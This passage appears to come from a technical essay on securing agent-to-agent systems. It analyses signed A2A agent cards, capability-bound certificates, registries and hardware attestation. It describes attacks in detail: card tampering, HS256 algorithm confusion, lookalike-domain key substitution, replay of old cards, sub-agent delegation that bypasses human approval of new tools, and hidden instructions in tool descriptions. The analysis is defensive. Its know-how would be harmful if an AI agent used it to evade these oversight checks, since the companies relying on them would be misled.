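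2. It encodes the header in Base64url, a variant of Base64 that is safe in web addresses.
3. It encodes the canonical card in the same way and joins the two with a full stop. The result is the signing input: `BASE64URL(header).BASE64URL(card)`.
4. It hashes the signing input and signs the hash with the private key. With ES256, the signature is a pair of 32-byte numbers, *r* and *s*, which take up 86 characters in Base64url.
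5. It adds the encoded header and the signature to the card.

In the finished card, the signature object looks like this (with both values shortened):

```json
"signatures": [
  {
    "protected": "eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiIs...",
    "signature": "QFdkNLNszlGj3z3u0YQG..."
  }
]
```

The object doesn't repeat the signed text, which is the card around it. It can also hold a third field, `header`, for extra information. The signature does not cover that field, so a client should never take a key's address from it.

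### Checking it, and changing the address

To verify the card, the orchestrator's software decodes the protected header and obtains the public key, either by following `kid` and `jku` or from its own store. It then canonicalises the card without its signatures, rebuilds the signing input and hashes it to get a number *z*. For ES256, the final check is a short calculation, where *Q* is the public key, *G* is a fixed point on the curve and *n* is the number of points that *G* generates:

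```text
u1 = z / s   (mod n)
u2 = r / s   (mod n)
P  = u1·G + u2·Q
accept if the x-coordinate of P equals r (mod n)
```

In the specification's last step, clients verify the signature "against the canonicalized payload", with no mention of the header. Code that followed this step literally would reject every validly signed card. In practice, a JWS library rebuilds the signing input correctly.

Now let someone with access to a registry's copy of the card redirect deliveries to their own server. In canonical form, the relevant part of the card changes from the first line to the second:

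```json
"supportedInterfaces":[{"protocolBinding":"JSONRPC","protocolVersion":"1.0","url":"https://agent.northway.example/a2a"}]
"supportedInterfaces":[{"protocolBinding":"JSONRPC","protocolVersion":"1.0","url":"https://agent.attacker.example/a2a"}]
```

The new address gives a different *z*, so the calculation produces a different point, whose x-coordinate no longer matches *r*. The attacker would need Northway's private key to find a new *r* and *s* that fit. AG2's client runs this check before it selects a transport, so it raises an error without sending the customers' addresses. It also checks cards that come from a registry or a saved file, and the extended card that some agents give to logged-in callers.

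The attacker's easier option is to delete the `signatures` field. A client that only checks signatures when it finds them would then accept the altered card as an ordinary unsigned one. AG2 prevents this by refusing every unsigned card once the operator has configured a verifier, but the client then can't use any agent whose publisher hasn't started signing.

A client also shouldn't trust the algorithm named in a signature's header, since an attacker who writes a new signature can write a new header too. JWS supports algorithms such as HS256, which use one shared secret for both signing and checking. If a library uses whatever algorithm the header names, an attacker can write `HS256`, use Northway's public key as the shared secret, and produce a signature that the library accepts. An automated reviewer flagged this risk in the Python SDK's first signing code, which sokoliva had submitted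 without a way for the client to list its permitted algorithms. The SDK now takes such a list, and AG2 advises operators to limit it to the algorithms they issue signatures with.

An intruder on Northway's own web server is harder to guard against. If the signing key is on a different machine and the intruder changes the card, the parcel company's check rejects the altered card. But AG2 lets a server adjust and re-sign the card for each request, which requires constant access to the key. AG2 recommends keeping the key outside the serving process, for example in a key management service. The intruder then can't copy the key, but may still be able to get the service to sign an altered card. And if the parcel company downloads the public key from a `jku` on the same web server, the intruder can replace both the card and the key set without using Northway's signing key.

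### A valid signature from the wrong key

An attacker who can't forge Northway's signature can replace it with their own. Whoever registered the lookalike domain northway-maps.example can generate a key pair, sign the altered copy of Northway's card with the private key, and publish the public key at `https://northway-maps.example/keys.json`. The new header's `jku` contains that URL, so a client that follows `jku` without further checks will fetch the attacker's key and find the signature valid.

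Secure connections don't prevent this. The JWS rule for `jku`, which A-SIT Plus' *jsonWebKeySetUrl* reproduces, is stricter than A2A's recommendation. The client MUST fetch the key set over TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, and MUST validate the server's identity. The attacker's server passes this validation because it really is northway-maps.example. None of A2A's verification steps compares the key with the organisation the card names under `provider`.

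The Linux Foundation's press release *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) presents signed cards as a feature for "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare, in a guide for one of the foundation's projects, is more accurate: "Signing fixes card integrity. It does not fix identity". Ghumare credits the specification with drawing the same distinction, which seems generous because the specification's introduction to signing states that clients can verify that a card "originates from the claimed provider". A client can do this only if it already knows the provider's key.

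One remedy is to tie the key to a domain, for instance by requiring the key set to be on the same host as the agent. Ghumare's sample code would pass this test, but the signed sample card in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* would fail. The card's decoded header points to a key set on example.com, while its agent runs on georoute-agent.example.com and its provider's website is on a third domain, examplegeoservices.com. A looser rule could accept any host under the same parent domain, but then, on a platform that gives every customer a subdomain, one customer could sign another's card.

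The lookalike passes even the strict rule, since its agent and keys are both on northway-maps.example. The rule is still useful for identifying which domain signed a copy of a card found in a registry, but the parcel company has to know that the real Northway uses northway.example.

Following `jku` also puts the client at risk, because before it can check anything, it has to fetch the key from an address that a stranger chose. Acunetix's *Unvalidated JWT jku parameter* warns that an attacker may use this to make a server send requests, for example to machines on the company's network that outsiders can't reach. It recommends a list of permitted key-set addresses. The client should refuse redirects and compare the full address against the list, because checking only the opening characters could let through `https://northway.example.evil.example/`.

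The other remedy is to ignore `jku` and use only keys that the client already holds. AG2's sample code does this with a function that returns the same stored key whatever the header contains. AG2's verifier passes the function `kid` and `jku` but not the card, so the function can't check which company the card names as its source. If the parcel company puts the keys of forty approved suppliers into one verifier, any of the forty could sign a card in Northway's name. A separate verifier for each supplier is safer. Looking keys up by `kid` alone would also be a mistake, because publishers choose their own labels and two can choose the same one. The specification's sample and Ghumare's both use `key-1`.

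*JWT BCP* (Sheffer, 2020), the IETF's best practice for a closely related kind of signed token, recommends that verifiers validate the issuer and not trust the claims they receive. A2A's signature header does not require an issuer field, so a client has to use its own records to validate the issuer.

All of this assumes that the private key is secret. Technical standards often print complete key pairs so that programmers can test their code, and a hurried developer can easily leave one in place. Lumar's checker looks for cards signed with these published keys, which anyone who has read the standard can use.

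### Replaying an old card

A2A's signature procedure does not prevent someone from presenting an old card as the current one. The required header fields identify an algorithm, a format and a key, but include no issue date or expiry, and the card itself has no field for either.

Suppose Northway's agent used to run at northway.oldhost.example. The company moved it, signed a new card with the same key, and let the old name lapse. An attacker registers the old name and uploads last year's card to a registry. The card is unchanged since Northway signed it, so the check passes, and the orchestrator sends its stops to the attacker. Old cards can help an attacker in other ways, such as by listing a skill that Northway has withdrawn or a weaker login method.

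A client can partly defend itself by treating a registry's copy as a pointer and downloading the current card from Northway's own domain. It can also remember the highest `version` it has seen and refuse anything lower. That check doesn't help on first contact, and Northway may change the card without raising the number, because `version` describes the agent, not the card. The specification suggests that servers derive the `ETag`, which clients use to check whether their saved copy is current, from either the `version` field or a hash of the card. If Northway uses `version` and edits the card without changing it, clients may keep using the old card even when there is no attacker, because the server keeps reporting that nothing has changed. The hash is the better choice because it changes when the card does.

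Northway can invalidate its old cards by retiring the key that signed them. Clients that download the key set will stop accepting those cards once any saved copy of the set expires, but clients with the key in their own store will keep accepting them until someone removes the key.

An expiry date in the protected header would be a more direct solution. A publisher can add one today, but ordinary A2A clients would ignore it. JWS lets a signer mark a header field as critical, which requires any verifier that doesn't understand the field to reject the signature. For now, marking the expiry date as critical would probably lock out nearly every client.

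Signed requests are usually better protected. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), an experimental study of delegation, each request has a signed envelope with the sender, the receiver, a timestamp and a nonce (a value used only once). The receiving agent records each nonce it accepts, so it can reject a second copy of a request. A public card can't work like this, because every reader gets the same file and may read it many times. An expiry date would suit it better, though Northway would have to re-sign its card regularly even when nothing had changed.

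### The server that answers

The signature covers the addresses in `supportedInterfaces`, so it shows that the key's owner listed agent.northway.example. When the orchestrator connects, TLS shows that the server is entitled to use that name. If both checks pass and the key is Northway's, the orchestrator has reached a host that Northway chose.

This also protects against one kind of copying. If northway-maps.example serves an unchanged copy of Northway's card, the signature is valid, but a correct client sends the task to the address in the card, which belongs to the real Northway. The attacker gains nothing unless the client sends tasks to the address where it found the card.

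However, only the host name links the card to the server. The server never has to prove that it holds the key that signed the card. If an attacker takes over the name, as in the case of the lapsed domain, TLS will authenticate the attacker's server. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), a draft that would encode agent cards as SD-JWTs, provides for a closer link called key binding, in which the party presenting the card also proves that it holds a private key tied to the card. A newer draft has since replaced this one.

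Neither check covers later messages. Lin stresses that a card signature does not sign a task request, prove who is calling or stop someone from replaying an operation. TLS and the server's own login checks have to provide those protections. Both checks also still pass if Northway changes the model behind the same address.

Signed cards cause a problem for companies that route agent traffic through a gateway. The gateway rewrites the addresses in each card so that requests pass through it, and a signature check cannot distinguish this change from the one the registry attacker made. Lin reports that version 0.10.0 of the company's own gateway rewrites the addresses but leaves the old signatures in place, so verification fails. Lin advises keeping signed cards away from the part of the gateway that rewrites them. A gateway could instead verify the original card and sign its own version, but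 its clients would then be trusting the gateway's key instead of Northway's.

### Hashing the key into the agent's identifier

Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems*, propose putting the key inside the card. They add an `identity` block with the agent's public key and two calculated values, where `||` means joining one value to the next:

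```text
agent_id       = SHA-256(public_key || domain || timestamp)
identity_proof = Sign(private_key, agent_id || skills)
```

A verifier downloads the card, recalculates the identifier from its three ingredients, and checks the proof with the public key in the card. If anyone adds a skill or rewords one, the proof fails. This is a capability binding, a cryptographic link between an identity and an exact set of capabilities.

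According to Malkapuram and colleagues, the identifier ensures global uniqueness and prevents impersonation. It is unique for practical purposes, but it doesn't prevent impersonation, at least when the verifier hasn't encountered the agent before. The domain in the formula is just text, so an attacker can generate a key, write "northway.example" next to it, add a timestamp, and calculate an identifier and a proof that pass both checks. Downloading the card from northway.example itself would give the verifier evidence of a link to the domain, but that evidence would come from TLS, not the hash.

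The proof also covers less than an A2A signature. In the sample card, the agent's address is in a top-level `url` field, which is in neither the identifier nor the signed text, so the registry attacker from the earlier example could change the address and the card would still pass. The agent's name, its description and the provider's name are also unprotected, though the provider's domain is covered because it goes into the identifier. An attacker could also switch off the identity block's flag for DPoP support without invalidating the proof. DPoP ties an access token to a key so that a thief can't reuse the token. Old cards remain valid too, because the timestamp goes into the identifier but doesn't limit how long the proof lasts.

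A self-signed proof shows that, at some point, whoever held this private key signed this list of skills under this identifier. It doesn't show that the holder is Northway or that the skills are real. It also doesn't show that the server now presenting the card has the key, because anyone can copy a proof along with the rest of the card.

The identifier is more useful to a verifier that has dealt with the agent before. If the parcel company recorded Northway's identifier last month, nobody can now present a different public key that produces the same identifier. Malkapuram and colleagues mainly need this property for a tamper-evident log of each agent's actions, in which every entry carries the identifier and a signature. They assume "prior enrollment", meaning that someone has already checked which real organisation owns the key. A2A leaves that check to its operators.

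### Trust stores and key rotation

Defenders of publisher signing can fairly answer that much of this criticism applies to clients that accept any key they are offered. A2A doesn't require clients to do this, and it expressly allows a trust store. The attack from northway-maps.example fails against a client with a trust store, because the attacker's key isn't in it. The parcel company can get Northway's key when it signs the contract, just as it gets the bank details. Its software can then check each new copy of the card without human help, wherever the copy came from.

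Publishers have to change their keys from time to time, so A2A lets a card carry several signatures. Northway signs the same card with both its old key and its new one. AG2's verifier accepts a card if at least one signature is valid, so customers who have either key can still verify it. Once all customers have added the new key to their stores, Northway drops the old signature.

The old signature on Northway's card doesn't authenticate the new key, because the canonical form leaves out the whole `signatures` field. Anyone can therefore add a second signature without invalidating the first. A client must never accept a new key from a second signature just because the first one was valid. It has to get the key from Northway's key set, over a connection to a domain it already trusts, or directly from the company.

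Because one valid signature is enough, a card is also only as safe as the weakest key the client still accepts. This hardly matters in a routine key change. But if Northway is replacing its key because someone stole it, the thief can sign a false card with the old key alone, and every customer who hasn't removed that key will accept it. Customers then need to delete the old key immediately, even if some of their orders fail until they have the new one.

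A trust store suits a parcel company with forty suppliers and a purchasing department. It helps much less when an orchestrator finds an unfamiliar agent through a registry search. The agent's card may have a valid signature, but the orchestrator has no entry for the key and nobody to ask about it. It can either reject an agent that may well be honest or accept a key it has no information about.

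## The view that a third party should certify identity and capabilities together

When an orchestrator meets an unfamiliar agent, a valid signature on its card adds little, because the publisher wrote the card and made the key. Supporters of third-party certification want an outside body to check the publisher and sign a statement that any company can rely on. One of their arguments is that this requires fewer introductions. If 1,000 companies each kept their own record of 500 publishers' keys, they would need up to 500,000 introductions. With one certifier that everybody trusts, each publisher registers once and each company installs one key, for 1,500 steps in total. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a shared registry of agents in *InterSAGE*, partly so that companies can do without pairwise agreements.

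The web's certificate authorities already do something similar for domain names. The more ambitious proposals for agents would also include the agent's capabilities in the signed statement.

### Credentials that outlast a change of tools

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, gives the main reason for certifying identity and capabilities together. Suppose an agent has a certificate for generating code and running unit tests, and then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its certificate stays valid because its key hasn't changed. Zhou calls this silent capability escalation. Identity platforms miss it because they tie an agent only to a key, and authorisation systems miss it because they check permissions only when they grant access.

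Hashing the agent's program doesn't solve the problem either, since an agent can discover new tools through MCP while it runs, without any change to its code. Zhou makes this criticism of BAID, which ties an agent's identity to its program. A2A's card signatures have a similar gap, because the old signature stays valid if Northway adds a payment tool without updating the card.

A certificate can't depend on everything the model reads, or each new message would invalidate it. Zhou therefore separates capabilities from context. A language model receives both as one sequence of tokens, but the software around it can tell them apart. Tool definitions rarely change and determine which actions the agent can take, while the constantly changing conversation determines which of those it does take. The certificate should cover only the capabilities, so that a new payment tool affects it but a new delivery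 address does not.

### The fields of a capability-bound certificate

Zhou's certificate extends X.509, the format of the certificates that browsers check. It has ten fields:

```text
cert = (id, id_parent, pk, μ, σ, κ, ρ, t_start, t_end, sig)
```

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `id`, `id_parent` | Identifiers of the agent and of its parent, which issues the certificate |
| `pk` | The agent's public key |
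| `μ` | Provider, name and version of the language model |
| `σ` | Skills manifest, with an identifier, a version, a hash and permissions for every tool |
| `κ` | Limits on credentials, further delegation, models and request rate |
| `ρ` | How reproducible the agent's output is, for later replay checks |
| `t_start`, `t_end` | Period of validity |
| `sig` | The parent's signature |

"Skills" here means the tools that the agent can call, whereas A2A's `skills` field describes its services in prose. The issuer reduces the manifest to a single hash, where `h` is the hash of a tool and `P` its permissions:

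```text
H_cert = SHA-256(canonical({(id_1, version_1, h_1, P_1), ..., (id_n, version_n, h_n, P_n)}))
```

For an open-source tool, `h` is the SHA-256 hash of the source code, so changing the code changes `h` even if the tool's name and version stay the same. Zhou's prototype sorts the manifest and encodes it in CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON, before hashing it. The order of the tools therefore doesn't affect the hash, unlike the order of skills in an A2A card.

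While the agent runs, the verifier computes the same hash over the agent's current tools and allows access only if the two are equal. Zhou's full check runs when an agent asks to use a credential, such as an access key for a database, and has four phases:

1. **Chain integrity.** The chain of certificates has to start at a root that the verifier trusts. Every signature has to be valid, and each certificate's limits have to fit inside its issuer's.
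2. **Capability binding.** The hash of the current tools has to equal the hash in the certificate.
3. **Trust constraints.** The credential must not be more sensitive than the agent's limit allows.
4. **Revocation.** Nobody may have revoked the certificate.

A failure in any phase means denial. The published algorithm never compares the current time with `t_start` and `t_end`, so an implementation needs a separate X.509 date check. The sensitivity tiers run from T0 (for humans only), the most sensitive, to T3, the least. Code that treated higher numbers as more sensitive would let an agent with a T2 limit use a T1 credential.

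### A route planner gains a payment tool

Suppose the parcel company requires a T2 credential to access its customers' addresses, and Northway's planner has a certificate with a T2 limit and two tools. A developer at Northway then adds a third tool from a marketplace so that the planner can pay bridge tolls in advance.

```text
certified:  optimise_stops 2.1.0, bridge_heights 1.4.0                    ->  H1
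running:    optimise_stops 2.1.0, bridge_heights 1.4.0, pay_toll 1.0.0    ->  H2
```

The next time the planner asks for addresses, its chain, tier and revocation status are still in order. But H2 doesn't equal H1, so the second phase fails and the planner gets no addresses. Deliveries stop even though toll payments are unrelated to the address list. They resume when someone with authority approves the new set of tools and signs a new certificate. Zhou requires a person or an organisation, not an agent, to make this decision.

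The parcel company's protection depends on who certifies the planner. In Zhou's scheme, certificates form a tree, with a certificate authority at the root, organisations and people below it, and agents below them. If the authority certifies Northway and Northway certifies its own planner, Northway can approve the payment tool by itself. The parcel company would receive a valid new certificate and would have to compare the new manifest with the one it reviewed to notice the change. Someone outside Northway has to consent only if the planner's direct parent is an independent certifier or the parcel company.

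Northway could also leave the planner alone and have it delegate toll payments to a sub-agent. The planner may issue the sub-agent's certificate, provided that the limits tighten:

```text
max_tier(child)        ≤  max_tier(parent)
max_depth(child)       <  max_depth(parent)
allowed_models(child)  ⊆  allowed_models(parent)
max_rate(child)        ≤  max_rate(parent)
```

If the planner has a depth of 1, its sub-agent gets a depth of 0 and can't delegate further. A planner with a T2 limit can't create a sub-agent with access to T1 credentials. An agent can never certify a person or an organisation.

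None of the four lines compares tools, though. The planner could certify a sub-agent for `pay_toll`, a tool the planner doesn't have, and all four phases of the check would pass. If the payment account requires a T1 credential, the tier limit still blocks the sub-agent. Otherwise, delegation can bypass the rule that a new tool needs fresh human approval. Requiring a sub-agent's tools to be a subset of its parent's would prevent this, but an agent could then no longer delegate to a specialist with tools it lacks.

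### What a matching hash leaves open

Many commercial tools are closed source, and for these the manifest contains only a hash of the public description (the name, version and interface). Suppose the planner uses a commercial traffic service whose vendor starts storing every address it receives. If the vendor doesn't change the description, the hash stays the same and the check passes. Zhou acknowledges this gap and relies on replaying old requests to detect changes in behaviour.

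The check is also much stronger for a company's own agents than for a stranger's, because it depends on who supplies the list of current tools. In one of Zhou's prototypes, a proxy sits between an agent and its tools and can see each call. A company can put such a proxy in front of its own agents but not inside Northway's network, so it has to accept the list that Northway's side sends. A compromised planner could keep sending the old list.

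A tool could also be added and then removed between two checks. Zhou states as a formal property that access stays denied from the moment the hashes differ, but the proof covers only the moment at which the two sets differ, and the four phases keep no record of past failures. If the planner drops `pay_toll` before its next request, it passes the check.

The manifest is least informative about the most powerful tools. If an agent may execute code, the certificate records that fact but not what code the agent will run. Such an agent could write its own payment client without adding anything to its manifest. Zhou's options are to sandbox these tools or to monitor them while they run. This kind of certificate works close to its best for a route planner with two narrow tools and close to its worst for a general-purpose coding agent.

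Zhou proposes delivering the certificate inside an A2A card, as an extension containing the certificate chain and the manifest hash. No phase of the check compares the tools with the card's prose, so Northway's claim that it doesn't store addresses is still unsupported.

### A maximum instead of an exact list

InterSAGE certifies less detail and needs fewer new certificates. Its Global Agent Registry signs an identity card with three parts:

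```text
AIC = Sign_registry(agent_id || public_key || S_max)
```

`S_max` is the largest set of permissions the agent may use, expressed in terms such as `fs.read` (read files) or `network.fetch`. Before signing, the registry checks the developer's key and the hash of the code package. It also ties the card to the login of the person who operates the agent and records where the agent will run. The developer declares `S_max`, the operator picks a subset of it, and the registry verifies that the operator's selection is within `S_max`.

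Whether the toll tool needs a new card depends on how finely the registry divides permissions. If the tool needs only `network.fetch` and Northway's agent already has that, the identity card stays valid. If the registry has a separate permission for payments, Northway has to go back for a new card. InterSAGE's identity card therefore binds the agent's identity only to the maximum it is permitted to do.

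The actual skills and tools have credentials of their own. A caller who discovers an agent makes four checks on each one:

- The issuer's signature is valid.
- The credential names this agent and no other.
- The permissions it needs fall within `S_max`.
- It has not expired, and nobody has revoked it.

The provider of an outside service checks the agent's identity card and then signs a credential containing that agent's identifier, so a copy is useless to anyone else. A skill is a package of code inside the agent, and its distributor signs the skill's description on publication, before knowing who will install it. The agent's own kernel, the protected component that holds its private key, later adds a signature attesting that the agent has the skill, so the evidence comes partly from the agent's side.

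When two agents work together, InterSAGE narrows their permissions once more:

```text
S_session = S_policy ∩ (S_max of A ∩ S_max of B)
```

This rule is safe but restrictive. Taken literally, it would let the parcel company's orchestrator hire Northway to pay a toll only if the orchestrator itself had permission to make payments, but companies often delegate a job because their own agent can't do it. Zou and colleagues present InterSAGE as a positioning paper, without benchmarks, so nobody has yet shown how often the rule would block such delegation.

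### Certifying a domain, a tool or a description

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) bases its design on domain names. A registration authority first automatically checks whether the publisher controls the domain. The agent then has two certificates. One is an ordinary server certificate for the host name, which stays the same from version to version. The other comes from a private certificate authority and contains a name such as `ans://v1.0.0.agent.northway.example`.

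Any change to the agent's software or capabilities requires a new version number and a new registration. This resembles Zhou's rule, but the company that hosts the agent must start the registration. If Northway adds the toll tool without telling anyone, both certificates stay valid. Courtney and colleagues say that ANS proves which version a publisher declared and when. A separate monitor compares the live card and domain records with the registered ones, but it can't detect tools that aren't listed on the card.

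Registering capabilities is also optional. Registration requires a domain, a version, one address and a certificate request, and the authority records a hash of the card's contents only if the publisher submits them. ANS is therefore mainly an identity system to which a publisher can attach capabilities.

Courtney and colleagues begin with a payment agent about to send $50,000 to a fake supplier on a lookalike domain. A basic ANS registration wouldn't stop this, because the owner of a lookalike domain also passes the domain test. The remedy is an optional outside identifier for the company, such as the Legal Entity Identifier that banks use. To protect against lookalikes, an orchestrator has to require this identifier and be able to tell which one belongs to the real Northway.

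According to Zhou, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), an extension of MCP, adds signatures and unchangeable versions to tool definitions to defend against rug pulls and tools that imitate others. A client can then detect if the definition of `pay_toll` version 1.0.0 has changed since yesterday. But ETDI signs each tool separately, so if Northway's planner acquires a properly signed `pay_toll`, every signature is valid and nothing flags the addition.

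In *Cartograph* (Agyemang, Agyare and colleagues, 2026), the buyer certifies the tools. The system sits between a company's agents and its MCP tools. The company's own language model writes a new description of every tool, and the company signs these descriptions and searches only them. The company may give the model the publisher's text as a hint but never copies it word for word. This stops publishers from winning searches by stuffing their descriptions with flattering phrases.

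The hint is a weak point. If the model reads the publisher's text while writing the new description, hidden instructions in that text may influence what it writes, and the company then signs the result. The published tests don't show how serious this is, because they covered cost, search quality, confusable tools and speed, but not hostile publishers. The main results also used cards from a simple bootstrap process instead of descriptions written by a language model. In those results, on 49 queries over 374 tools, Cartograph put the right tool among its top five 82% of the time, against 59% for a keyword search. Agyemang and colleagues also say that the signature doesn't show that the tool itself is harmless.

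In the SD-Card draft by Nandakumar and Jennings, a registry issues the agent card itself, after checking that the agent may claim the capabilities in it. How the registry does this is outside the draft's scope, although it is the hardest part. The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who signs | What the signature covers | If an agent gains a payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's certificate | The agent's parent, which may be its publisher | Identity, model, exact tools and limits | Access stops until the parent signs again |
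| InterSAGE | A global registry | Identity and maximum permissions | The identity card stays valid if the tool fits the maximum |
| ANS | A private certificate authority | Domain and declared version | The certificates stay valid unless the publisher registers a new version |
| ETDI | The tool's provider | One version of one tool's definition | The check passes if the new tool has a valid signature |
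| Cartograph | The company that uses the tools | Its own descriptions of them | It covers only tools that the company connects and describes itself |
| SD-Card | A registry | Hashes of the card's fields, plus a few open ones | The old card stays valid until it expires or the registry revokes it |

### Permission and competence

All these designs certify what an agent is, has or may do, but not that it does the job well. Zhou's manifest can show that the planner has a tool for looking up bridge heights, but not that the planner uses it for every route or that the heights are right.

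Zou and colleagues' claim that under InterSAGE "an agent cannot advertise capabilities it does not possess" is fair if a capability means authorised access to a tool. But agents also describe their expertise with tags such as `legal-review`, which Zou and colleagues keep separate from permissions and which are not used in enforcement. An agent can give itself that tag even if it is bad at legal review.

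Certifying competence also requires different evidence from certifying permissions. To check a permission, a verifier tests whether one set contains another, and every verifier gets the same answer. To certify competence, someone would have to send the planner a few hundred test deliveries and count the routes blocked by a low bridge. The result would be an error rate for one model on one set of roads, and it would be out of date as soon as Northway changed the model. Zhou's certificate does name the model and its version, so a tester could attach a result to that combination. However, the manifest hash covers the tools and would not change if Northway ran another model without disclosing it.

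The Agent Name Service (ANS) separates these questions. Its registration authority establishes only who the agent is. Outside auditors report on how well the publisher runs its operations, and scoring services collect transaction records and disputes. The project's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, adds that applications "still decide what a peer may do". This division seems sensible, since a domain registrar has no particular ability to judge an agent's route planning.

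### Revealing only part of the list

In the basic form of Zhou's check, the verifier has to see the whole manifest to hash it. Northway's competitors could then learn which tools its planner relies on, and an attacker could look for a version with a known flaw.

SD-Cards let an agent withhold parts of its card. In version 02 of the draft, the predecessor of draft-nandakumar-agent-sd-card, the registry picks a random value, the salt, for each field that the agent may want to hide, and computes a hash:

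```text
disclosure = BASE64URL([salt, "skills", [ ...the skills... ]])
digest     = SHA-256(disclosure)
```

The registry signs a card that contains only the digest, and gives the disclosure to the agent. To show its skills to a caller, Northway sends the disclosure with the card. The caller hashes the disclosure and looks for the result among the signed digests. The salt stops other callers from guessing a short value and checking the guess against the digest.

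Version 02 has mistakes in these steps. Its worked example uses one salt for every field, although the text elsewhere calls for a different salt for each. A caller who had received one disclosure could then test guesses about the others, such as the true-or-false settings in `capabilities`. The draft's instructions for verifying skills also have the verifier hash the decoded disclosure, but the registry hashed the encoded one, so a verifier that followed them literally would reject valid cards.

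The draft states that callers can't link an agent's separate appearances. But every card openly shows the agent's name and an identifier that must stay the same across cards, so two callers can compare cards and see that they dealt with the same agent.

A more basic problem is that an agent can use the same mechanism to hide a payment tool from the parcel company. Zhou's privacy option partly addresses this with BBS+ signatures, which let an agent prove facts about a signed certificate without showing all of it. Northway could prove that a trusted issuer signed the certificate, that the model is on an approved list and that the current tools still match the certified hash. The parcel company would learn that the tools hadn't changed, but not what they were. It would still have to ask about the tools that concern it, or trust the issuer to have refused to certify anything dangerous.

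### Power and mistakes at the certifier

A body that certifies agents can also exclude them. In InterSAGE, revoking an agent's identity card also revokes the card of every agent below it in the delegation chain, so one wrongful revocation could stop all of a company's agents. Zou and colleagues reply that the registry could be a federation or run on a distributed ledger instead of being a single organisation.

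ANS likewise allows anyone to run a registration authority. But clients in a federation would download the root certificates of all compliant authorities from a Federation Registry, and whoever runs that registry would presumably decide which authorities are compliant. Commercial interests also matter, since Courtney works for GoDaddy, which sells domain names, and GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* describes the company's own implementation of ANS.

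Adding certifiers reduces the power of each but creates more points of failure. If a client accepts certificates from any of twenty authorities, an impostor needs to fool only one. Two security analyses largely set this problem aside. Zhou assumes that attackers can't compromise certificate authorities, people or organisations, and Zou and colleagues assume an honest registry.

A transparency log makes a certifier's mistakes visible. It is a public record to which the operator can only add entries, usually in the form of a hash tree. With four entries, a simplified version looks like this:

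```text
left  = H(H(e1) || H(e2))
right = H(H(e3) || H(e4))
root  = H(left || right)
```

The operator signs the root. To prove that the log contains `e3`, it supplies `H(e4)` and `left`, and anyone can recompute the root from these and `e3`. This is an inclusion proof, and it needs only about 20 hashes for a million entries. A consistency proof shows that a newer root extends an older one, so the operator hasn't removed or rewritten earlier entries. ANS requires both kinds of proof, and its strictest verification level, Gold, includes a check against the log.

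If an authority wrongly gives an attacker a certificate for agent.northway.example and logs it, Northway can find the entry and complain. But someone has to be monitoring the log, and the attacker may have been at work for hours before the entry is noticed. Northway is less likely to notice a certificate for a lookalike name, because the entry is under that name instead of its own. The log also doesn't help outsiders recognise that an authority approved overly broad permissions, since that entry looks like any other. The log's operator could also show different roots to different people, who would discover this only by comparing the roots they received.

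The log has a privacy cost too. ANS makes each agent's full history available without a login, so competitors could follow Northway's releases.

### A new certificate for every change

Agents change often, and a stricter binding requires new certificates more often. Under ANS, a developer who fixes one line of code has to create a key, request a certificate, wait for the domain check, install the certificate and update the domain's records. Courtney and colleagues provide software that reduces this to one command. An earlier design, in GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale*, revoked the old identity certificate as soon as the version changed. That gives a clean record, but a customer who had pinned the old version would abruptly lose access to the agent.

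Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates needs about 520 certificate operations a year. To make this manageable, Zhou suggests certifying a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool, or using short-lived certificates that renew automatically.

A certificate for a range of versions weakens the guarantee because it can't specify the exact code of each release, so a malicious update within the range could pass. Automatic renewal also weakens it by removing the human approval that was the point of the scheme, unless the issuer separates routine changes from important ones. The issuer could renew automatically when only a tool's version changes, and require human approval when the manifest gains a tool or a permission. Northway's toll tool would then need approval, but a compromised update to its bridge data would be renewed automatically.

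## The view that the running software itself should be attested

A certificate records a past approval. If Northway later swaps the planner's model without telling anyone, the certificate can stay valid and the card stays the same. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy of machine identities, describes the general problem that an agent can hold a correctly issued credential while it runs a compromised model. Supporters of attestation therefore want the parcel company to get evidence from the machine that answers, at the time it answers.

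A signed statement from the agent isn't enough, because the software under suspicion writes it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares an agent's signed records to a logbook kept by a plane's crew, who may well be honest but are reporting on themselves. A flight recorder is better evidence because another company builds and seals it. For an agent, the equivalent is a chip with a signing key that Northway can't extract or use to sign statements of its own choosing.

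### From measurement to session

In remote attestation, one machine gives another signed evidence of what software it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334, 2023) defines the roles in this procedure.

| Role in RATS | Who plays it for the route planner |
|---|---|
| Attester | The machine that runs the planner and produces evidence about itself |
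| Endorser | The chip maker, which vouches for the hardware's signing key |
| Reference value provider | Whoever supplies the expected measurement of the planner's software |
| Verifier | A service that compares the evidence with the expected values |
| Relying party | The parcel company, which decides whether to send addresses |

The parcel company can run the verifier itself or pay someone else to. If Northway ran it, the result would be another self-report.

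The hardware is usually a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected mode of a processor meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or changing a program's memory. In simplified form, the exchange goes like this:

1. When the machine launches the planner, the hardware hashes the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The planner generates a key pair in protected memory and never lets the private key out.
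3. The orchestrator connects and sends a nonce.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the nonce and the planner's public key:

```text
bound     = SHA-256(nonce || planner_public_key)
signature = Sign(hardware_key, measurement || bound)
```

5. The verifier checks that the chip maker has certified the hardware key, that the signature is valid, that `bound` matches the nonce and the public key, and that the measurement equals the expected value.
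6. The orchestrator sends the van's stops only over a connection secured with that public key.

If the public key were not included, a dishonest operator could run the approved planner on one machine and a different program on another, and forward every challenge to the first. Including the key no longer protects against this if the encrypted connection ends at a load balancer outside the TEE, because unmeasured software then sees the addresses.

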